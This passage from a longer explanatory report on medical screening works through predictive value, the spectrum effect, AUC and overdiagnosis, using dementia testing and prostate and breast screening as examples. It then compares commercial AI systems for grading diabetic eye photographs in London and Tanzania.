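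The same arithmetic applies to machine learning. Rogers and colleagues trained three kinds of model, including a neural network, on health data from American Indian communities to predict three conditions that differed in prevalence. Sensitivity and specificity stayed high, but predictive value was lower for the rarer conditions.

### Adding a second test

A service can give a second test to everyone who tests positive on the first and refer only those who test positive on both to a clinic. Suppose the second test also has 85% sensitivity and specificity, and its errors are independent of the first test's. It would flag 1,806 of the 2,125 people with dementia whom the first test found, and 2,194 of the 14,625 false positives. The number referred would fall from 16,750 to 4,000, and the predictive value would rise from 13% to 45%.

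The second test wrongly clears 319 people with dementia whom the first test caught. With the 375 the first test missed, the pair misses 694 of the 2,500, so its sensitivity is 72%. Its specificity is nearly 98%. Any rule that requires two positive results raises specificity but lowers sensitivity, and the people with dementia it misses may be falsely reassured.

The gain also depends on the two tests making different mistakes. Someone who does badly on a memory test because of poor hearing, little schooling or depression will probably do badly on another memory test the next week. If the second test flagged half of the false positives instead of 15%, about 7,300 people without dementia would still go to clinic and the predictive value would be 20%. But if the results were correlated, people with dementia who failed the first test would also be more likely to fail the second, so the second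 test would miss fewer cases.

A different kind of test should help more. Questionnaires such as the AD8 ask a relative or friend about changes in the person's memory and behaviour, so the person's schooling or nerves on the day should affect the result less. But the UK National Screening Committee noted that some older people have no one suitable to ask, and they may be among those who most need help.

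### Repeated rounds

Screening programmes invite people repeatedly, so a person without the disease has several chances of a false positive. If specificity is 95% and rounds are independent, 23% of people without the disease would get at least one false positive over five rounds (1 − 0.95⁵). At 85% specificity, 56% would.

Errors in repeated screening are not independent, because causes such as limited schooling, poor hearing or an old scar on the retina will still be there at the next appointment. Among the 97,500 people without dementia, five rounds at 95% specificity produce 24,375 false positive results. These would fall on about 22,000 people if the errors were independent, or on 4,875 people, five times each, if the test were wrong for the same people every time. The actual number is somewhere in between. Where the same people keep getting false positives, staff can record the harmless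 explanation after the first assessment and stop recalling them for it.

Missed cases are also correlated between screening rounds, because a person whose education or intelligence masks the decline may pass several times. If the rounds were independent, five would catch almost everyone with dementia. People whose decline is masked become easier to detect as the disease progresses, but by then some of the benefit of early detection is lost.

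Later screening rounds tend to have a lower predictive value because the first round finds cases that built up over years, while the next finds mostly people who have developed the disease since. If 1% of those invited to a later round had undiagnosed dementia, the original test's predictive value would fall to about 5%. A one-off study therefore overestimates the predictive value of a programme that runs for decades.

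### Why accuracy falls outside the study

These calculations hold sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changes. In practice they change too, because they depend on who takes the test. Usher-Smith and colleagues call this the "spectrum effect" rather than "spectrum bias" because the variation is inherent in tests.

Most diseases have no clear boundary between people who have them and people who don't, and every test has some error, so a test is most likely to misclassify people near the boundary. A study with few such people will overstate the test's accuracy. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test evaluated in an antenatal clinic, where the women are either plainly pregnant or almost certainly not. The test would do worse in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

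They also describe an imaginary test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. In a study comparing 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 orthopaedic patients, the test has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In a study of the general population, it has 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of patients have a bacterial infection, 78% of positive results would be correct at the first study's accuracy and 50% at the second's. In the dementia cohort, the same accuracy figures would give 45% and 19%.

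A dementia study that compares diagnosed patients with healthy volunteers has the same flaw. In a screened population, the test is more likely to miss people with dementia because some are at a very early stage, and more likely to flag people without it because some have poor thinking caused by depression, medication or mild cognitive impairment.

Research on the Mini-Cog, a brief test of memory and clock drawing, shows how much the spectrum effect could matter. The UK National Screening Committee describes a review of three community studies, one of which found 99% sensitivity and 93% specificity. Two of the three left out people with "questionable" dementia, and two had an unusually high share of participants with dementia. In primary care, the only study that reviewers judged to be at low risk of bias found 76% sensitivity and 73% specificity. In the 100,000-person cohort, 27% of positive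 results would be correct with the first pair of figures and 7% with the second. The two studies were done in different places, so the spectrum effect may not explain the whole gap.

When a test developed among patients with symptoms is used for screening, its sensitivity typically drops but its specificity rises, because many of the people screened are far from the diagnostic boundary. A review of 23 meta-analyses, cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues, found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them, with specificity falling by 0.1% to 0.5% for each extra percentage point of prevalence. So a tool developed in a memory clinic may raise fewer false alarms in the community than the clinic's figures suggest, but miss a larger share of cases.

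The remedy is to test the tool on the people the programme would invite, but this is expensive. At 2.5% prevalence, researchers would have to give about 4,000 people a full diagnostic assessment to include 100 with undiagnosed dementia. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, described a similar problem with hearing tests for children starting school. Hearing loss was so rare that they had to recruit children with and without it separately. They acknowledged that this design cannot estimate predictive values directly and that methodologists advise against it beyond the first evaluation of a test.

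### What the area under the curve leaves out

Studies of AI tools often summarise accuracy in one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the probability that the test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

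The AUC doesn't depend directly on how many people have the disease, so it cannot give the share of positive results that are right. It also covers every cut-off at once, whereas a programme has to use one. Suppose the test scores of people with and without dementia follow two bell curves of equal width. A test that reaches 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity then has an AUC of 0.93. The same test, at four cut-offs, would do this in the cohort:

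| Specificity | Sensitivity | Cases found | False positives | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 2,350 | 29,250 | 7% |
| 85% | 85% | 2,125 | 14,625 | 13% |
| 95% | 67% | 1,675 | 4,875 | 26% |
| 99% | 40% | 1,000 | 975 | 51% |

All four rows have the same AUC. For half of its positive results to be correct, the test has to miss 60% of the people with dementia. The earlier gain from raising specificity to 95% assumed a better test that lost no sensitivity. Moving the cut-off on the existing test instead means missing 450 more cases.

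A high AUC does not establish how many positive results will be wrong. In studies pooled by reviewers, the AD8 separated people with dementia from everyone else with an AUC of 0.92, but its sensitivity was higher than its specificity, so the UK National Screening Committee expected false positives. The AUC can also change with the mix of people tested, which is known as the spectrum effect. In *MMSE in primary care practice*, Tortora, Teixeira and colleagues (2025) gave the MMSE to 390 older people living in the community and found an AUC of 0.75. The best cut-off gave 77% sensitivity and 65% specificity, so about 5% of positive results in the cohort would be correct.

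### What a false positive costs

Few studies have measured what a false positive on a dementia test does to people. The most direct evidence is an American trial, described by the UK National Screening Committee, that compared screening with no screening in 4,005 primary care patients aged 65 or over. Researchers found no difference in health-related quality of life over 12 months. This is some reassurance that screening does no widespread lasting damage, but the trial compared averages across whole groups. If 15% of the people screened had a false positive, any harm to them would shrink almost sevenfold in the group average, so a trial of this size could easily miss it.

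Chambers and colleagues write that people wrongly labelled as having dementia may face stigma, leave work early, lose the right to drive and, in some places, lose health insurance. They don't estimate how often this happens. Most of these harms would follow from a wrong diagnosis, so a person whose positive test a clinic soon overturns may suffer only some weeks of worry. *A re-evaluation study and literature review on AD8 as a screening tool* recommends a higher cut-off, and testing people who already show signs of impairment, partly to spare others needless anxiety.

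False positives from AI screening would generally do little harm in diabetic eye screening in England, because a human check would follow quickly. Under the proposed pathway, a human grader would look at every photograph the software flagged before the patient heard anything. Each false positive would take only a little grading time, but this adds up, and some products flag far more healthy eyes than others. False positives do more harm where software is the sole reader, because a patient hears on the spot that something may be wrong, then has to travel to a hospital to learn that it isn't.

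That reply mostly fails for dementia at present, because there is no photograph for a second person to recheck. Checking a positive result means a diagnostic assessment with interviews, further tests and often a scan, and the person knows throughout that the doctors are looking for dementia. After the Department of Health began paying GP practices £55 for dementia diagnoses in 2014, memory clinics reported seeing more people with depression and with memory problems not caused by dementia, according to Chambers and colleagues. Some of those people may have benefited, since depression is treatable, but a GP can look for depression without first raising the possibility of dementia.

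A quick and accurate second test would narrow the gap between the two diseases. With the pair of independent tests described above, 12,750 of the 16,750 people who first tested positive could get an answer without going to a clinic. The other 4,000 would still have to go, and more than half of them would not have dementia.

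## What is overdiagnosis, and can AI make it worse?

Suppose two women of 78 take a memory test and both score below the cut-off. The first had slept badly and couldn't hear some of the questions. A memory clinic assesses her and finds nothing wrong, so her result was a false positive. The clinic finds a real decline in the second woman and diagnoses mild cognitive impairment. Her memory gets no worse, she keeps running her own home, and six years later she dies of heart failure. Her diagnosis was correct, but it never mattered to her health, so it was an overdiagnosis.

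The UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for prostate cancer* (2025) separates the two harms in the same way. A false positive suggests a cancer that isn't there, while an overdiagnosed cancer is real but would never have caused symptoms or shortened the man's life. Further tests usually reveal a false positive but only confirm an overdiagnosis, so a second test or higher specificity would not help the second woman. Accuracy studies count her as a true positive, so a tool that found many more people like her would score better on sensitivity and predictive value.

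When she was 78, nobody could have told her that the diagnosis would not matter. An early case that will progress looks the same as one that won't, according to *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, so doctors manage them all the same way. Hofmann (2017) calls this the core of the problem in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis*. Nor can patients find out after treatment, since a man whose prostate has been removed cannot learn whether his cancer would have progressed.

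### Counting the excess cases in a trial

In theory, researchers could observe overdiagnosis directly by testing everyone, telling nobody the result and waiting to see who died without ever having a diagnosis. That would be unethical, as Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis Using Long‐Term Follow‐Up*, so researchers compare the two groups of a randomised trial instead. Just after screening, the screened group has more diagnoses because the test has found disease early. Over the following years the control group catches up as people develop symptoms, while the screened group has fewer new cases than usual. Any excess that remains after a long enough wait is an estimate of overdiagnosis:

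$$\text{Overdiagnosed share} = \frac{P_{\text{screened}} - P_{\text{control}}}{R}$$

*P* is the share of each group diagnosed by the end of follow-up, and *R* is the share of the screened group whose disease the screening test found.

Brentnall and colleagues applied this to CAP, a British trial that invited about 196,000 men for a single test for PSA, a blood protein that often rises with prostate cancer. After 15 years, 7.08% of the invited men and 6.94% of the control group had a prostate cancer diagnosis, an excess of 0.14 percentage points. Screening had found cancer in 1.19% of the invited men, so the excess was about 12% of the cancers that screening found (0.14 ÷ 1.19), with a confidence interval of 0% to 27%. The trial team estimated one in six, according to the University of Bristol's *Screening with a PSA test has a small impact on prostate cancer deaths*.

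Estimates of overdiagnosis depend heavily on how long researchers follow participants. In CAP, the excess was about 80% of the screen-detected cancers after five years and 40% after ten. A trial that stopped at five years would have produced an estimate nearly seven times too high, and the excess may still be shrinking at 15 years.

It also depends on age, because an older man is likelier to die of something else before his cancer causes symptoms. Brentnall and colleagues combined the trial's figures with English death rates:

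| Age at screening | Chance of dying within 15 years | Share of screen-detected cancers overdiagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 16% |
| 59 | 20% | 20% |
| 64 | 30% | 24% |
| 70 | 49% | 32% |
| 80 | 89% | 58% |

These projections assume that the cancers behave the same way at every age. If they grow faster in younger men, the real gap between young and old is wider than projected.

### The UK NSC's count for prostate screening

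In November 2025 the UK National Screening Committee estimated what would happen if 1,000 men aged 50 to 60 had a PSA test. About 100 would test positive. After an MRI scan, 34 of them would have a biopsy. Of those, 28 would be diagnosed with cancer, and two would live longer as a result.

About 72 men in this count have a false positive, which an MRI scan clears up in most cases. Of the 28 with cancer, up to 20 are probably overdiagnosed and 12 of those overtreated, according to Cancer Research UK's *Modelling the outcomes of prostate cancer screening* (2025), a chart based on the committee's figures. Five years after surgery, almost 20% of men leak urine and 50% have erectile problems.

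The count is less certain than it looks. The committee's minutes describe a single test, but Cancer Research UK later explained that the numbers of positive results and diagnoses come from a Swedish trial with repeated rounds of screening over four years. The number of lives saved comes from two other trials, with 15 and 23 years of follow-up. The figure of 20 rests partly on clinical judgement.

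Twenty out of 28 is 71%, far above the estimates from CAP. The committee's model gives a figure in between, about half of screen-detected cancers at age 60. The gap is partly a matter of definition, because the trial method counts only cancers that would never have been found without screening, whereas the 20 also include cancers that doctors judged to be more serious than they were. At the CAP rate for a man of 59, about six of the 28 would be overdiagnosed, which is three times the number of men who live longer. The true number for repeated screening is probably higher, since later rounds catch cancers at an earlier stage.

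The harm from overdiagnosis depends on what doctors do after the diagnosis. Prostate Cancer Research (2026), a charity that campaigns for wider screening, argues that the danger has fallen because most men with low-risk cancer now have monitoring instead of treatment. The share who had surgery or radiotherapy fell from 16% in 2018–19 to 7%. That is an improvement, but in the British ProtecT trial, which Cancer Research UK used for the chart, 61% of men with the lowest grade of cancer switched from monitoring to treatment within 15 years.

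### Mild and moderate retinopathy

*Screening and overdiagnosis* explains that overdiagnosis can occur in any disease that a test finds before symptoms, and that it becomes more likely the earlier the test finds the disease. Diabetic retinopathy has a long early stage. The tiny bulges of background retinopathy (R1) may stay the same for years or disappear, and many older people with diabetes die without losing any sight because of them.

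Researchers can follow the natural course of mild retinopathy more easily than that of cancer, because doctors don't operate on or inject eyes at this stage, and the screening programme photographs them again at the next appointment. A health service can use these photographs to count how many eyes got worse, stayed stable or improved.

A randomised trial called Protocol W tested early treatment of more advanced disease. It enrolled 328 American and Canadian adults with moderate to severe retinopathy, roughly the British grade R2, who did not yet have new vessels or swelling at the centre of the macula. *Four-Year Visual Outcomes in the Protocol W Randomized Trial of Intravitreous Aflibercept* (Maturi, Glassman and colleagues, 2023) compares 200 eyes that received preventive injections of aflibercept, a drug that suppresses abnormal vessels, with 199 that received sham injections. If an eye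 in either group developed dangerous complications, doctors treated it with aflibercept.

After four years, the estimated chance of a vision-threatening complication was 34% with preventive injections and 57% with sham injections. But vision was about the same in both groups, with average losses of 2.7 letters on the eye chart in the treated eyes and 2.4 in the others. Patients in the preventive group had 11 injections on average, against three in the sham group, according to the NIH's *Early anti-VEGF treatment of diabetic retinopathy yields no benefit to visual acuity* (2023). The trial's leader concluded that the best approach was regular monitoring, with treatment only when an eye needs it.

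The finding supports screening, since the patients who waited kept their sight only because specialists were watching them closely. But it undermines the idea that finding damage sooner always allows better treatment. More than four in ten of the untreated eyes went four years without a serious complication, so early injections would have been unnecessary for them. If injections don't improve vision at this stage, they can't justify using software to detect still milder damage. The software's benefit would have to come from closer monitoring, or from prompting patients to control their blood sugar and blood pressure.

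Retinopathy sometimes improves without treatment. *Update on Management of Non-proliferative Diabetic Retinopathy without Diabetic Macular Edema* reports that in PANORAMA, a separate trial of aflibercept in moderately severe to severe retinopathy, 12.8% of untreated eyes improved by at least two steps on the severity scale within two years. Half of the untreated eyes developed serious complications over the same period, so such improvement is uncommon at this stage. Milder disease generally progresses more slowly, which leaves more room for overdiagnosis.

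### Mild cognitive impairment and amyloid

In follow-up studies, roughly a fifth to a quarter of people with mild cognitive impairment later test as normal. The share is closer to a tenth in memory clinics and nearer a third in some community samples. A screening programme would recruit from the community, so the higher rates should apply.

Some of these people were false positives, and others had a real but temporary problem caused by depression, illness or medication. The definition of impairment also produces part of the effect. Researchers often call a score impaired if it falls at least 1.5 standard deviations below the average for people of similar age and schooling. About 7% of healthy people score that low on any one test. If a healthy person takes five tests whose results are independent, the chance of at least one low score is 29%. Scores on different memory tests are correlated,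 so the real figure is lower, but a longer battery can still label more healthy people as impaired unless its designers correct for this.

People whose scores return to normal are still more likely to decline later than people who never had low scores, so the reversion rate can't serve as an overdiagnosis rate. To measure overdiagnosis, researchers would need to know how many people with the diagnosis die before they have any trouble in daily life.

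Testing for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, raises the same problem at an earlier stage. The buildup often starts a decade or two before symptoms, and brain scans, spinal fluid tests and now blood tests can detect it. Among people with normal thinking, about one in ten have raised amyloid at age 50 and more than four in ten at 90. Many will never develop dementia. Specialists disagree about whether people with raised amyloid and normal thinking have Alzheimer's disease. An American working group decided in 2024 that abnormal biomarkers alone are enough to diagnose it, while an international group regards most such people as being at risk.

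At the death rates in the prostate table, if amyloid took 15 years to cause symptoms, about half of men with newly raised amyloid at 70 would die before symptoms appeared, as would nearly nine in ten at 80. The second figure is too high for the many 80-year-olds who will already have had amyloid for years. Even so, unless treatment before symptoms turns out to delay dementia, most people who learned the result in old age would get no medical benefit from it.

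### How AI could find more harmless disease

One worry is that software detects fainter signs of disease than people do, such as a single tiny bulge in a retinal blood vessel that a tired grader would miss. Whether this leads to overdiagnosis depends on who acts on the result. Under the pathway proposed for England, a human grader could overrule the software, and a patient with confirmed R1 would not go to hospital. Those safeguards are missing if software is the only reader and refers everyone with any retinopathy to a specialist.

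Training labels are a less visible problem. A grader's "R1" or a radiologist's "cancer" records what an expert saw, not what the disease did afterwards. In *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*, Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014) similarly complained that researchers usually judge medical tests on whether they detect a disease, and seldom on whether they detect a stage of it that matters. Software that copied expert graders perfectly would add no overdiagnosis, but it would reproduce whatever overdiagnosis they already cause.

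*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of a mammography system. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and are often more aggressive, the share stayed at about 45%. This suggests the software had become better at recognising cancers that radiologists already recognised. It is weak evidence about the effect of training labels, though, because many interval cancers leave no trace on the earlier mammogram that software could learn from.

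Cheap testing is the best-documented cause of overdiagnosis, although the evidence predates AI. In South Korea, thyroid cancer diagnoses rose more than sixfold between 1999 and 2008 as ultrasound checks spread, while deaths barely changed. In well-resourced regions, almost half of thyroid cancers in men and more than 80% in women may be overdiagnosed, according to *Beyond Overdiagnosis*. Like ultrasound, a retinal photograph or a memory test on a phone is quick and painless. If software removes the need for a trained person, it also removes the main limit on how many people take the test. The oldest people have the most reason to take a memory test, and they are also the most likely to be overdiagnosed.

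Incidental findings are abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the test. Graders in England already report signs of other eye diseases. Software trained only on retinopathy would ignore them, reducing incidental findings but missing some disease. A developer could instead train one system to report a dozen conditions from the same photograph, but each added condition would lead to more overdiagnosis. This argument is plausible but rests more on reasoning than on measurements.

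### The extra cancers in MASAI

The best test so far of whether AI finds more harmless disease comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software used each mammogram's estimated risk to assign it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported 29% more cancers with AI and no significant rise in false positives. They said the harm to watch for was detecting slow-growing, harmless cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, also counted the cancers that appeared in the next two years.

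| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Invasive cancers found at screening | 270 | 217 |
| In situ cancers found at screening | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers after two years | 420 | 355 |

An in situ cancer has not spread beyond the duct or lobule where it began, and many never would. The AI group had 23 more in situ cancers, an increase of half, which could be a sign of overdiagnosis. However, 12 of the 23 were of the highest grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 21 were of more aggressive subtypes and about 32 were luminal A, the subtype with the best outlook. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, took this to suggest benefit rather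 than overdiagnosis. That interpretation is generous, because a small cancer confined to the breast may be a dangerous one caught early or a harmless one that would have stayed small.

AI found 76 more cancers at screening, and the AI group then had 11 fewer interval cancers, though that second difference could be chance. That leaves 65 extra cancers after two years. Some would have turned up at the control group's next screening round, and some may be overdiagnosed. It is far too early to say how many are overdiagnosed, because the excess in CAP was about 80% at five years and later shrank to 12%. If AI mostly found cancers earlier, the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers than the control group at later rounds.

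Overdiagnosis could have inflated the trial's sensitivity figures. The researchers reported 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, calculated as the share of all cancers in each group that were detected by screening. If all of the 65 were overdiagnosed, sensitivity with AI would be 77%, and more than half of the improvement would disappear. The mix of cancer types makes this extreme case unlikely.

### How AI could find less of it

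Developers could train software on patients' outcomes instead of experts' assessments. Eye screening is well suited to this because it produces repeated photographs of the same eyes, and researchers have built systems that rank people by their risk of progression. This approach is harder for cancer, where treatment interrupts the disease's natural course, and for dementia, where a good dataset needs a decade or more of follow-up and must account for people who die of other causes.

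A programme can also partly control how much extra disease it finds by changing the cut-off or the way it uses the software. In MASAI, the software scored mammograms from 1 to 10, and radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false positive, according to Hernström and colleagues. Other trials used AI differently and found fewer extra cancers. Detection rose by 4% in a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with software, and by 13.8% in a Korean study where software assisted a single reader, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

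Raising the cut-off has a limited effect on overdiagnosis because the score would need to measure danger, and most scores measure how sure the software is that a sign is present. A sharp photograph of one harmless bulge can score higher than a blurred photograph of a dangerous eye, so a stricter cut-off discards doubtful cases and keeps clear but trivial ones.

Risk prediction has the same weakness, as prostate screening shows. Men with a BRCA2 variant tend to develop fast-growing cancers at a younger age, so the UK NSC's model predicted less overdiagnosis among them. The government has accepted the committee's recommendation to screen some of these men, and England expects to begin in 2027, according to Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends prostate cancer screening for men with a BRCA2 gene* (2026). Black men have a lifetime risk of prostate cancer of about one in four, compared with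 one in eight for white men, but the model estimated that 44% of the cancers found by yearly screening of Black men aged 55 to 60 would be overdiagnosed. Selecting people who are more likely to have a disease raises the share of positive results that are correct, but it reduces overdiagnosis only if their disease is also more likely to harm them. A dementia risk score that relied mainly on age would increase overdiagnosis, because it would select the people with the most undiagnosed disease and the fewest years left for it to affect them.

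## Does AI grade diabetic eye images as well as trained people?

Most of the software tested finds about as many cases of severe retinopathy as the NHS's primary graders do. Results are more mixed for the mildest damage that still calls for closer monitoring, and the systems that detect it best also flag a great many people who don't need further assessment. The most useful evidence for England is a study that ran eight systems on the same photographs.

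### The North East London study

For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited 25 companies that had a CE mark for their software, or might soon have one. Eight took part. The researchers ran the software themselves on every photograph that the North East London programme took in 2021 and 2022, about 1.2 million in all. No company had trained its system on these photographs or could see the human grades.

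The study had complete grades for 201,438 screening visits by 126,365 people. About 39% of the visits were by South Asian patients, 32% by White patients and 17% by Black patients. The reference standard was the final human grade in the worse eye, which was referable at 24,479 visits (12%). The study had to be this large because the researchers wanted reliable figures for each of the three main ethnic groups, and proliferative retinopathy (R3) is rare. Only 1,978 visits had it.

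A result counted as positive if the system reported any retinopathy, could not assess the photographs or failed to run, because a person would have to check the photographs in all three cases. The first three columns of figures show sensitivity and exclude visits whose photographs human graders could not grade.

| System | Referable disease | Pre-proliferative (R2) | Proliferative (R3) | Flagged without referable disease | All visits flagged | Predictive value |
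|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 69.5% | 74% | 17% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 39.8% | 48% | 26% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 60.1% | 65% | 19% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 25.5% | 34% | 34% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 44.0% | 50% | 22% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 98.9% | 97.1% | 19.1% | 28% | 39% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 13.5% | 23% | 47% |
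| Retmarker | 83.7% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 24.6% | 33% | 33% |
| Primary graders | 94.6% | 95.4% | 95.8% | Not reported | – | – |

The systems differ mainly on patients with background retinopathy and damage at the macula (R1 with M1). This group makes up three-quarters of referable cases, so it largely determines the figures in the first column. MONA missed about 3,870 referable visits, about 3,740 of them in this group. It missed about 63 visits with proliferative disease, compared with about 12 for EyeArt.

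Most of the missed patients were not in immediate danger. Rudnicka and colleagues looked at what happened after 18,887 visits where the patient had referable disease but good eyesight. Depending on the system, the software cleared 5 to 24 patients whom the programme referred urgently to hospital, and 6 to 56 whom it referred less urgently. The programme brought most of the rest back for new photographs within one to six months, but they would have waited a year or two if the software had cleared them.

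### Working through one system

EyeArt has the best balance among the three systems that matched the graders on referable disease. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 120 have referable retinopathy. EyeArt flags 118 of them (98.2%) and misses 2. It also flags 350 of the 880 people without it (39.8%). So 118 of its 468 positive results are correct, a positive predictive value of 25%. The published figure is 26% because it leaves out ungradable visits.

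Many of the 350 "false" positives are real findings. The software reports any retinopathy, but the study tested it on referable retinopathy, so an eye with a few harmless bulges counts as a false positive. About half of EyeArt's false positives had background retinopathy (R1). Among people with no retinopathy, EyeArt flagged 26%, NEC 61% and MONA 4%.

The researchers estimated that software could cut human grading by 26% to 77%, based on the share of visits each system cleared. The 77% estimate is for MONA, which missed 16% of referable disease. The three systems that matched the graders could cut grading by 26% to 51%, or slightly less if people recheck a tenth of the cleared photographs.

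### What counts as matching a human grader

The study's reference standard favours the human graders because it is partly based on their own decisions. A second grader checks only one in ten of the eyes that a primary grader passes as healthy. If primary graders wrongly pass 100 people with referable disease, about 10 get a second look and the other 90 are recorded as healthy. If the software correctly flags all 100, 10 count as correct and 90 as false positives, while the graders appear to have missed 10 people instead of 100. So the software is probably somewhat better than the table suggests, and the graders somewhat worse.

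Graders also had information that the software lacked, including the patient's age and eyesight. When the researchers counted anyone with eyesight of 6/12 (about half as sharp as normal) or worse as positive, sensitivity for referable disease rose to between 87% and 99%, and the share of visits flagged to between 35% and 77%.

A second problem favours the software. Rudnicka and colleagues concluded that all eight systems did at least as well as primary graders on pre-proliferative and proliferative disease. They compared software reporting any retinopathy with graders reporting *referable* retinopathy, which is a harder task. If a grader mistakenly marks a proliferative eye as R1, the photograph still goes to a second grader, who can correct the grade.

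If detecting any retinopathy counts as a success for the graders, their sensitivity rises to 99.4% for pre-proliferative disease and 98.4% for proliferative disease. Only EyeArt and NEC exceed both figures, though EyeCheckup AI comes close. This is the fairer comparison for a system that decides which photographs a person looks at, but it is also the one in which the reference standard favours humans most. On balance, we can safely say that two or three of the eight systems match a primary grader.

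### Age and ethnic group

Software trained mostly on one population may do worse on others, for example because the colour of the retina varies with ethnicity. For pre-proliferative and proliferative disease, each system's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups. It varied by up to seven points among the oldest patients, whose cataracts and small pupils lead to poor photographs.

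The gaps were wider for referable disease as a whole. DRISTi found 91% of cases in White patients and 84% in Black patients, and Retmarker had a similar gap. MONA's sensitivity was 90% in people under 30 and 76% in those aged 75 or over. Human graders also did worse with older patients, but their sensitivity was at least 92% in every age group. EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC matched or beat the graders in every age and ethnic group.

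False positives varied more between groups. Among patients without referable disease, EyeArt flagged 48% of Black patients, 36% of White patients and 56% of those aged 75 or over. In England, this would mostly add work for graders. In a clinic where the software is the only reader, Black and older patients would be more likely to make unnecessary trips to a specialist, which would be unfair even if the software detected disease equally well in every group.

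### The UK NSC's verdict

Reviewers for the UK National Screening Committee found 72 relevant articles on accuracy published between June 2020 and December 2025. They concentrated on seven that compared commercial software with human graders, in the UK or in countries with similar health systems. Across the 25 comparisons in these seven articles, the software's sensitivity was higher than the humans' in 10, similar in 6 and lower in 9. Its specificity was lower in 12 of the 17 comparisons that reported it. The reviewers judged that only some systems met criteria 4 and 5, which cover a validated test and an agreed cut-off.

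"Similar" meant that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is easy to achieve in a small study. Human sensitivity also varied widely. Graders found 94.6% of referable cases in London, but German ophthalmologists in a study by Poschkamp and colleagues found 78%, and retina specialists reading photographs in a Californian study by Dow and colleagues found 70%. IDx-DR, an AI system, had a sensitivity of 90%, which was higher than the German doctors' but lower than the London graders'. The patients and photographs differed between these places, so a claim that software "matches humans" means little without details of the humans it was compared with.

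Only three systems matched or beat people on both sensitivity and specificity, and each result has a weakness. The researchers who tested RetinaLyze did not fix its cut-off in advance. In the Czech study of Aireen, agreement between the software and two groups of doctors served as the correct answer for most patients, so the software was partly judged against its own output. The third system is not named, so no health service could buy it on this evidence.

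In an American test, Lee and colleagues (2021) compared seven systems from five companies, which agreed to take part only if they were not named. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, report that sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 51% to 86%, and that the results were worse than the companies' own. They argue that independent tests naming every product should become standard. Several of them ran the London study or a similar one in Tanzania, so they are recommending the kind of research they do themselves, but the gap between the companies' figures and Lee's supports their argument.

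Companies that expect to do badly can stay out of a study that publishes their names. Seventeen of the 25 companies invited to the London study did not take part. The eight that did may have better systems than the market as a whole, or may have trained them on similar patients.

### The same systems in Tanzania

The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a comparison of four systems on 2,068 photographs of 689 people in the Kilimanjaro region. Graders from the English programme set the reference standard. Of the 689 people, 379 (55%) had referable disease, a much higher proportion than in London, and 93 had proliferative retinopathy. Three systems found all 93, and the fourth, SELENA+, missed one.

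Three of the four were also in the London study. The table gives London sensitivities with ungradable visits counted as needing referral, the closest match to the main Tanzanian figures.

| System | Sensitivity, London | Sensitivity, Tanzania | Specificity, London | Specificity, Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OphtAI | 83.5% | 83.9% | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| Remidio | 80.3% | 93.7% | 80.9% | 70.3% |
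| MONA | 75.2% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 76.8% |

OphtAI had the highest sensitivity of the three products in London and the lowest in Tanzania, and its specificity ranking also reversed. The researchers did not design the Tanzanian study to determine which product was best, and the software versions or settings may have differed. The patients certainly differed. The Tanzanian group had many advanced cases, and so more disease that was easy to see, which may be another instance of the spectrum effect. A ministry that chose a product based on the London results could easily choose the wrong one for Kilimanjaro.

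Predictive value differed even more. About 79% of Remidio's positive results were correct in Tanzania, compared with 39% in London, mainly because the disease was more common in Tanzania.

### Choosing the cut-off

The cut-off for a positive result can matter as much as the choice of product. Poschkamp and colleagues tested one system, RetCAD, at three cut-offs on the same 1,618 patients, of whom 267 had referable disease. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers worked out the counts:

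| Cut-off | Cases found | Cases missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's | 188 | 79 | 83 |
| Best sum of sensitivity and specificity | 232 | 35 | 234 |
| Lowest, set to refer more people | 250 | 17 | 418 |

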